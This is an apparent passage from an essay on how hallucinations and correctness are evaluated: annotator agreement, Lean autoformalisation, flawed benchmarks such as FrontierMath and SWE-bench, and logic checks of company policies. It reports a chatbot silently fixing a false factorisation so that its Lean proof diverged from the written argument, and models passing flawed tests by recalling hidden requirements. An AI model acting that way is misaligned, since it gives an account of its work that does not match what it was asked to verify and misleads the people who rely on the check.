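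*Halluscoring 2026*, for example, counts a wrong answer that expresses uncertainty as an error but not as a hallucination. Annotators who follow this convention will agree with one another whether or not it defines hallucination well. Similarly, annotators who trust the same incorrect reference answer will make the same mistake, a problem that also affects mathematics and coding benchmarks.

Selecting annotators can produce higher agreement than ordinary readers would reach. Of the 18 people who attempted Thomson and Reiter's qualification task, 10 made no effort and 4 took part but failed. To pass, they had to find at least 70 per cent of the errors already marked in a sample text. The three who did the main work were all men aged 30 to 60 who regularly played or watched basketball. Screening is sensible because someone who doesn't know the game can't check a report on it, but the resulting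 kappa measures agreement among people with similar knowledge, not how a newcomer would understand the report.

Automatic graders can share conventions too. With correctness prompts, the OpenAI and Anthropic graders agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.78, slightly more than most of them agreed with the human annotator. Where they disagreed with the annotator, the graders may have made the same mistakes, or the annotator may sometimes have been wrong, since the labels come from one person. A majority vote among graders cannot settle which it was, so somebody has to check the disputed answers against the evidence.

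### One label or the whole distribution

When annotators still disagree after discussion, the evaluator can keep all their labels, but most benchmarks use only one. Thomson and Reiter recorded the majority opinion, and the annotators for *Halluverse-M^3* discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a more elaborate procedure for answers based on retrieved documents. In the first round, two annotators labelled each sample. If they disagreed, two more joined, and two more after that if there was still no clear majority. For the second round, the researchers used a statistical model to analyse the pattern of everyone's labels and removed the annotators it identified as unreliable. This is a good way to remove careless annotators, but it could also remove someone who consistently uses a word in a less common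 sense.

The labels apply to sentences, and each answer receives the strictest label given to any of its sentences. Longer answers are therefore more likely to fail by mistake. If annotators wrongly flag each correct sentence with an independent probability of 5 per cent, a correct answer of ten sentences will fail about 40 per cent of the time ($1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$).

*FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of summaries written by ten language models, instead adds labels for doubtful cases. As Tamber and colleagues explain, "unwanted" applies when the summary contradicts the article or adds unsupported information, "benign" when the added information is supported by world knowledge but not by the article, and "questionable" when the classification is unclear. The year "2016" in the summary about Zac Goldsmith would fit the benign label, but under a yes-or-no label it would have to count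 as either faithful or a hallucination.

Even with the extra labels, annotators agreed poorly on which cases were benign or questionable, just as the boundaries of the middle category are disputed in three-valued logic. Hallucination detectors were only around 50 per cent accurate on *FaithBench*, but this figure doesn't apply to ordinary summaries because *FaithBench* uses articles whose summaries had often caused detectors to disagree.

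Keeping the distribution of labels preserves information that a majority vote discards. Suppose an output contains ten claims and 40 per cent of annotators would flag each one. The majority passes all ten, so the output is scored as having no errors, although the average annotator would flag four. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argued that models of inference should predict the whole range of human judgements. Reiter also objects to the assumption in most research that a statement either is or isn't a hallucination.

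But a distribution of annotators' labels doesn't separate mistakes from differences of opinion. If one annotator in three overlooks a wrong score, a third of the labels will be "correct" even though the score is wrong. Measuring a distribution accurately also takes many annotators. With three, the only possible shares are 0, 33, 67 and 100 per cent. With 50, a share of 60 per cent still has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, and annotating each basketball report would cost about 480 dollars at Thomson and Reiter's rates of pay.

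A reasonable compromise is to correct slips, rewrite the instructions where they have gaps, and keep the distribution of labels only for the remaining cases. The evaluator can still choose a single label when a decision requires one, such as whether to publish a report. Releasing the individual labels takes little work and lets other people combine them differently. For these reasons, *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* plans to release its sentence-level labels.

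## Which tasks have a formal notion of correct output

Nobody needs a panel of annotators to decide whether 17 × 24 = 408. The symbols have an exact meaning, the rules of multiplication give the same result whoever applies them, and a calculator can check the answer at once. A task has a fully formal notion of correct output if it meets five conditions:

1. The outputs belong to a language with a fixed meaning, so nobody has to interpret them.
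2. A correctness relation determines which outputs are right for each input, and it gives the same result whoever applies it.
3. Somebody can write down the whole reference.
4. A check of any output ends in a reasonable time.
5. The specification, which is the formal statement of what an output must satisfy, captures what the user wanted.

The first three conditions are enough for a formal definition. If the fourth fails, the definition still exists, but nobody can apply it in every case. If the fifth fails, a program can check the output exactly, but against something other than what the user asked for.

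### Ten tasks

| Task | Fixed meaning | Independent of the judge | Written reference | Feasible check | Captures the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machine-checked proof | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the theorem is stated as intended |
| Query to a closed database | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | If the query matches the question |
| Code with tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Often not |
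| Applying company rules | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Whether a citation exists | Yes | Yes | Partly | Usually | Partly |
| Summary | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Biography | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Legal advice | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Political essay | No | No | No | No | No |

A closed database treats anything it doesn't contain as false, so every query has an exact result. But a manager who asks for September's sales could mean all 500 orders or only the 460 that customers kept. These are different queries, and the database doesn't determine which one the manager wanted.

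It is easy to check whether a court case exists if the court publishes a complete list of its judgments. No catalogue lists every published article, so a failed search for an article is evidence, but not proof, that a model invented it. Users usually also want the source to support the claim, and Fan and colleagues found that many real sources did not.

The last four tasks fail the first condition because their outputs are in ordinary English. A developer could still set a formal standard for parts of those outputs, for example by requiring every biography to give a birth date in a fixed format and checking the date against a civil register. The rest of the biography would have no formal standard.

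### Guarantees for tasks with an exact rule

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Rautenberg and Schippkus, 2026) restricts its results to "specific tasks", such as finding a particular word in a known text. A specific task has a fixed input, a fixed prompt, a deterministic function $C$ and a required value $c_0$. An output $X$ is correct if $C(X) = c_0$ and a hallucination otherwise.

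With such a sharp line between right and wrong, they can calculate how much repetition helps. If the model answers correctly with probability $p$, and $N$ runs are independent, then:

$$P(\text{all } N \text{ answers are wrong}) = (1 - p)^N$$

If each of five independent runs is right with probability $p = 0.6$, the chance that all five are wrong is about 1 per cent. A right answer still has to be identified, and Rautenberg and Schippkus use a second language model for this. If that model accepts 75 per cent of right answers and 25 per cent of wrong ones, about 18 per cent of the answers it accepts are wrong. If each accepted answer must also win a majority of 17 further independent votes, the share falls to about 0.3 per cent.

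In experiments with a small open-weight model on three word-finding tasks, the measured rates matched the formulas. However, Rautenberg and Schippkus simulated the judge with a program that randomly reversed the correct verdict a quarter of the time, so the votes were independent by construction. A real grader that misreads an answer once is likely to misread it again, and extra votes would then help much less, just as extra annotators don't settle what "frontcourt" means.

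Restricting the guarantee to these tasks is still the right approach, because the probability of a hallucination has no exact value until somebody specifies what counts as one. But any deterministic function satisfies the definition, even a bad one. If $C$ compares strings exactly and $c_0$ is "Paris", the answer "Paris." counts as a hallucination because of its full stop. The task then meets the first four conditions but fails the fifth.

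### Exact definitions that are hard to check

First-order logic defines exactly when a formula follows from others, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide every case. A program can list all possible proofs one after another, and if the formula follows, it will eventually find a proof. If the formula doesn't follow, the search may never end, and there is no general way to tell whether a running search will end.

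Other theories have an algorithm that always finishes but can be far too slow. Presburger arithmetic covers statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication of variables, such as:

$$\forall x\, \exists y\, (x = y + y \;\vee\; x = y + y + 1)$$

The statement that every whole number is even or odd can be written using only addition, equality and logical symbols. In 1929, Mojżesz Presburger showed that an algorithm can decide whether any such statement about whole numbers is true. In 1974, Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that for some of these statements of length $n$, any algorithm needs at least $2^{2^{cn}}$ steps, where $c$ is a positive constant. If $c$ were 0.1, a statement of 100 symbols could take $2^{1024}$ steps, or about $10^{308}$, which is more than any computer could perform.

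These are worst cases. Existing programs decide many practical Presburger statements in a fraction of a second, and most first-order problems people set are much easier than the hardest ones. If the check must work every time, the task can also be changed to require the model to supply a proof with its answer. A program may be unable to find a proof, but it can check one by confirming that each step follows a rule. Under this requirement, a true statement without a proof counts as incorrect.

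### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs for a computer to check. Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem small_sum : 2 + 3 = 5 := rfl
```

The statement comes between the colon and `:=`, and the proof comes after. With `rfl` as the proof, Lean computes both sides and checks that they are equal. If the 5 were a 6, Lean would reject the proof. Proofs can take thousands of lines, but a small part of Lean, the kernel, checks every step. The keyword `sorry` marks a gap in an unfinished proof, so evaluators have to reject any proof that contains it.

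If the theorem is already stated in Lean, a Lean proof meets the first four conditions about as well as anything can. But mathematicians usually write in English with some symbols, so the theorem must first be translated into Lean. Researchers call this autoformalisation when a machine does it. Lean can't check whether the translation means the same as the original.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the problem with the sentence "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." In the real numbers, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive. Here are three translations for a compact set $K$ and a continuous function $f$, in ordinary logical notation:

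| Version | Extra condition | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A | $K$ is not empty | $\exists x \in K\; \forall y \in K\; f(y) \leq f(x)$ |
| B | None | $\exists x \in K\; \forall y \in K\; f(y) \leq f(x)$ |
| C | None | $\forall y \in K\; \exists x \in K\; f(y) \leq f(x)$ |

Version A is the theorem mathematicians have in mind. Version B is false, because the empty set is compact and contains no point where the function could attain a maximum. Version C reverses the order of "there is" and "for every", which makes it trivial, since for any $y$ we can choose $x = y$. Requiring a proof rules out version B, because nobody can prove a false statement in Lean, but it doesn't rule out version C, which has a very short proof.

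In a pilot study, *The Faithfulness Gap* found that 19 per cent of one system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning. A mistranslated theorem can also do damage if it enters a library and other proofs rely on it.

The example also shows that "faithful" has more than one sense. The English sentence doesn't include the condition that the set is non-empty, so version B is the literal translation. Version A adds that condition, which a mathematician would take for granted. Version A would violate the instructions reproduced in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026), which require a model to produce a "literal translation" and forbid additional hypotheses. The instructions describe the main failure of autoformalisation as producing statements that Lean accepts but that are wrong, empty or trivially true. They tell the model to leave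 a gap in the proof rather than weaken the theorem.

One way to test a translation is to compare it with another that experts trust. *ProofBridge* (2025) calls it an unsolved challenge to measure directly whether an English theorem and a Lean theorem have the same meaning. It instead compares the machine's theorem $\tilde{T}$ with a reference theorem $T$, which it assumes to be faithful, by trying to prove in Lean that:

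$$\tilde{T} \leftrightarrow T$$

This gives an exact result, but logical equivalence is weaker than sameness of meaning. Any two theorems are logically equivalent, so with no limits on the proof, one could prove that $2 + 3 = 5$ is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. The test is therefore informative only when the proof of equivalence uses simple steps that don't prove each theorem separately. It also needs an existing, trusted Lean version, which a new result won't have.

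Without a reference theorem, evaluators use a language model to judge whether a formal theorem expresses the same proposition as the English. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) combines this judgement with a check in Lean that the proof establishes the theorem. Using a grader model brings back the kind of judgement that Lean was supposed to remove.

### A verified theorem with an unverified argument

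Even if the theorem is translated perfectly, the Lean proof may not match the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot running GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, a true theorem with a wrong proof. The theorem states that $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative for $x \geq -1$. The proof relied on this factorisation:

$$p(x) = (x - 1)(x + 1)^2$$

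The equation is false, because at $x = 0$ the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. The correct factorisation is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the chatbot silently found the right factorisation and produced a valid proof. Lean accepted this proof, which showed that the theorem was true, but the original written proof still contained the false equation.

Bastounis and colleagues explain why a model's Lean proof is likely to depart from the reasoning it was meant to formalize. The model keeps revising the proof until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that procedure rewards the model for preserving the original reasoning. If that reasoning is wrong, the model can succeed only by replacing it.

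They found similar differences in OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The proof claims that a solution can "blow up", or become infinite, in a finite time. OpenAI published a paper in English together with a formalisation in Lean. One lemma in the paper bounds the first $m$ derivatives of a function using the first $m + 4$ derivatives of another function $F$. The closest result in the Lean code needs $m + 5$:

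$$\text{Paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m_y} \leq C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}_y} \qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m_y} \leq K_m \|F\|_{C^{m+5}_y}$$

The Lean version is weaker because it requires more information about $F$ to reach the same conclusion. In a second example, a bound on fluid pressure, both the inequality and the proof method differ.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem, and they don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. How much the differences between the paper and the code matter depends on what the reader wants. A reader who only wants to know whether solutions can blow up has strong evidence, as long as the main theorem is translated faithfully. A mathematician who uses the paper's $m + 4$ bound would be relying on a claim that the Lean code Bastounis and colleagues examined doesn't establish. If one false claim makes an output a hallucination,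 verifying the main theorem doesn't rule out a hallucination, because the theorem is only one claim in a paper of more than a hundred pages.

They also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical English, and that the problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This is partly because some phrases have a definite meaning only if a certain mathematical statement is true. For example, "the smallest even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes" refers to a number only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and nobody knows whether it is. This is another worst-case result, which rules out a perfect translator but doesn't measure how often translation of ordinary theorems goes wrong. The 19 per cent from the pilot study is more relevant evidence on that question.

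### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

OpenAI has released some mathematics with complete formal checks and some with partial ones. For its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026), people wrote up each argument with the help of the model that had found it, and the model then formalised every argument in Lean.

OpenAI's next release, on 6 October 2026, was much larger, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems or groups of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The release included Lean versions of many but not all of the proofs, and OpenAI acknowledged that results without a Lean version could contain issues.

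Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three a day after releasing them. It also revised 14 more, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a report by the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg. The same report says a company representative stated that about half of the results had come out without full verification.

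Mathematical tasks therefore don't automatically meet the five conditions. A proof in English has to be read by somebody who understands the subject. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026), about ten research problems that OpenAI's model had attempted, describes correctness as hard to establish without expert review. Experts usually agree in the end on whether a proof works, so proofs come closer to meeting the second condition than political essays do. They fall short mainly on the first condition, because the text needs interpretation, and on the fourth, because a careful reading of 722 manuscripts would take years of expert time.

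### Wrong answer keys

Many mathematical benchmarks ask for a final answer, such as a number, rather than a proof, so a program can compare it with the stored answer. FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems written by mathematicians, works this way. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and the grading program scores that answer 1 or 0 without needing a language model to interpret it.

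Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the FrontierMath benchmark, originally estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The version released on 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Together, these were 42 per cent of the original 350 problems.

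An error can be in the question as well as in the stored answer. The institute's first public example problem contained a meaningless formula, as discussed under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. The mathematician who wrote the problem confirmed the mistake but thought "nonsense" was too strong a word for the whole problem, because models had apparently worked out what he meant from the context. Taken literally, the question had no right answer, but competent readers could still identify the intended one.

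Some problems can be checked without an answer key. If the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 are correct by multiplying them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems includes only problems whose solutions a program can verify, even though nobody knew the solutions when the collection appeared. Checking solutions this way removes wrong answer keys as a source of error, though the program could still test for the wrong property.

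Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 unsolved problems stated in Lean. A checker designed to withstand attempts to cheat verifies the proofs. The problem statements have weaker safeguards against error. An existing project had formalised 50 of them, and Epoch AI used AI to formalise the other 18. It reviewed these itself and warned that they might contain errors, since its staff are not Lean experts.

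### Tests that miss what the user wanted

Code has a fixed meaning, and a test suite returns the same result whoever runs it. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real bugs in open-source Python software. The model receives the existing code and a description of the bug, and it passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests. Three software engineers screened each problem before it was included.

In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent, which comes to 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark even if every other problem is sound:

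| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details of the solution that the description doesn't require | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

In one problem, the task was to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints, notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a repair that did everything the user asked would fail if its function had a different name. In another problem, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests covered all three even though the description covered only one.

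Flawed tests can also reward a model for remembering the original solution. One problem required an `edit_only` parameter, which the description didn't explicitly mention. GPT-5.2 solved it, and its written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation a few months later, when it estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. It found that some tests demanded too much, some were so weak that incomplete repairs could pass, and some task descriptions were misleading. A separate audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent.

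Frontier models' scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, only 70 per cent are sound, so at least 10 per cent of the benchmark must be broken tasks that the best model passed. A model may pass a broken task because it guessed or remembered a hidden requirement, or because the tests did not check for a feature it left out.

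Reviewers also disagreed about which tasks were broken. OpenAI's AI-assisted review flagged 200, while its engineers flagged 249. They differed most on weak tests, which were the most common flaw in 9.4 per cent of tasks according to the engineers but in only 4.1 per cent according to the AI-assisted review. Deciding whether a test suite captures the request takes judgement, even though running the suite does not.

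### Translating company rules into logic

Many companies want chatbots to answer questions about their own rules. This looks more promising than general question answering because the company writes the reference and has authority over it. Several systems translate the rules into logic and then test each answer against them. The best known is Automated Reasoning checks from Amazon Web Services, which became generally available in August 2025 and works roughly as follows:

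1. A language model reads the policy document and extracts variables and logical rules, which the company's staff can inspect and correct.
2. When a chatbot answers a customer, language models translate the question and the answer into the same variables.
3. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, compares the answer with the rules.

Let $P$ be the policy's rules, $F$ the facts the customer has given and $A$ the answer. If $P$, $F$ and "not $A$" cannot all be true, the answer follows from the rules and facts and is valid. If $P$, $F$ and $A$ cannot all be true, the answer contradicts them and is invalid. If both combinations are possible, the rules and facts don't determine whether the answer is true. These checks automate the questions about logical consequence that van Deemter recommends.

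Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy", which is a maximum rather than an average. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025), Amazon researchers report soundness above 99% on their own benchmarks, meaning the system very rarely declares an answer valid when it isn't. A system could achieve this by approving very few answers, so a company also needs to know how many valid answers the system fails to approve.

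Consider an invented shop with this policy: "Customers may return an item for a refund within 30 days of delivery, or later if they had reasonable grounds for the delay." Let $d$ be the number of days since delivery, $g$ the statement that the customer had reasonable grounds, and $r$ the statement that the shop owes a refund. The policy becomes:

$$r \leftrightarrow (d \leq 30 \;\vee\; g)$$

The time limit is easy to formalise, though the shop has to decide whether the day of delivery counts as day 0 or day 1, and whether the deadline applies to when the customer posts the item or when the shop receives it. Once the shop writes these choices down, a program can apply them.

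"Reasonable grounds" has become the single letter $g$, and the formula contains no rule for deciding whether $g$ is true. Suppose that the chatbot tells each of these customers, "Yes, you can have a refund":

| Customer | What the solver can determine |
|---|---|
| Returns the item after 12 days | Valid |
| Returns it after 45 days, having been in hospital for a month | Not settled |
| Returns it after 45 days, having forgotten about it | Not settled |

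Most people would accept the hospital stay and reject forgetting, but the solver can't distinguish them. The language model that translates the conversation might set $g$ to true for the customer in hospital, and the solver would then report that the answer is valid. The result would look like a proof, but its only difficult step, classifying the reason as reasonable, came from a language model.

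The shop could define reasonable grounds as a hospital stay of at least seven days. The rule would be exact, but it would turn away a customer who had spent the month caring for a dying parent, so it would change the shop's policy. A better solution is to write rules only for the clear cases. A long hospital stay makes $g$ true, forgetting makes it false, and a member of staff decides anything else. The program then gives fewer verdicts, but each follows from rules the shop has accepted.

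### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia decided a real dispute of this kind, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in February 2024. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of his ticket being issued, even if he had already travelled. It also linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which said that the policy did not apply to requests made after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused his request.

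The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. But a logical check can find the sort of error it made. If $a$ means that the request comes after the journey and $b$ means that the reduced fare is available, the page states that $a \rightarrow \neg b$. The chatbot stated that both $a$ and $b$ could hold, which contradicts the rule regardless of what "bereavement" means.

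Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answers, and that Moffatt could have found the right information by following the link. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. It ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

The chatbot's mistake did not change the fare policy, and a solver could have shown that the answer contradicted it. But before awarding damages for negligent misrepresentation, the tribunal had to judge whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer.
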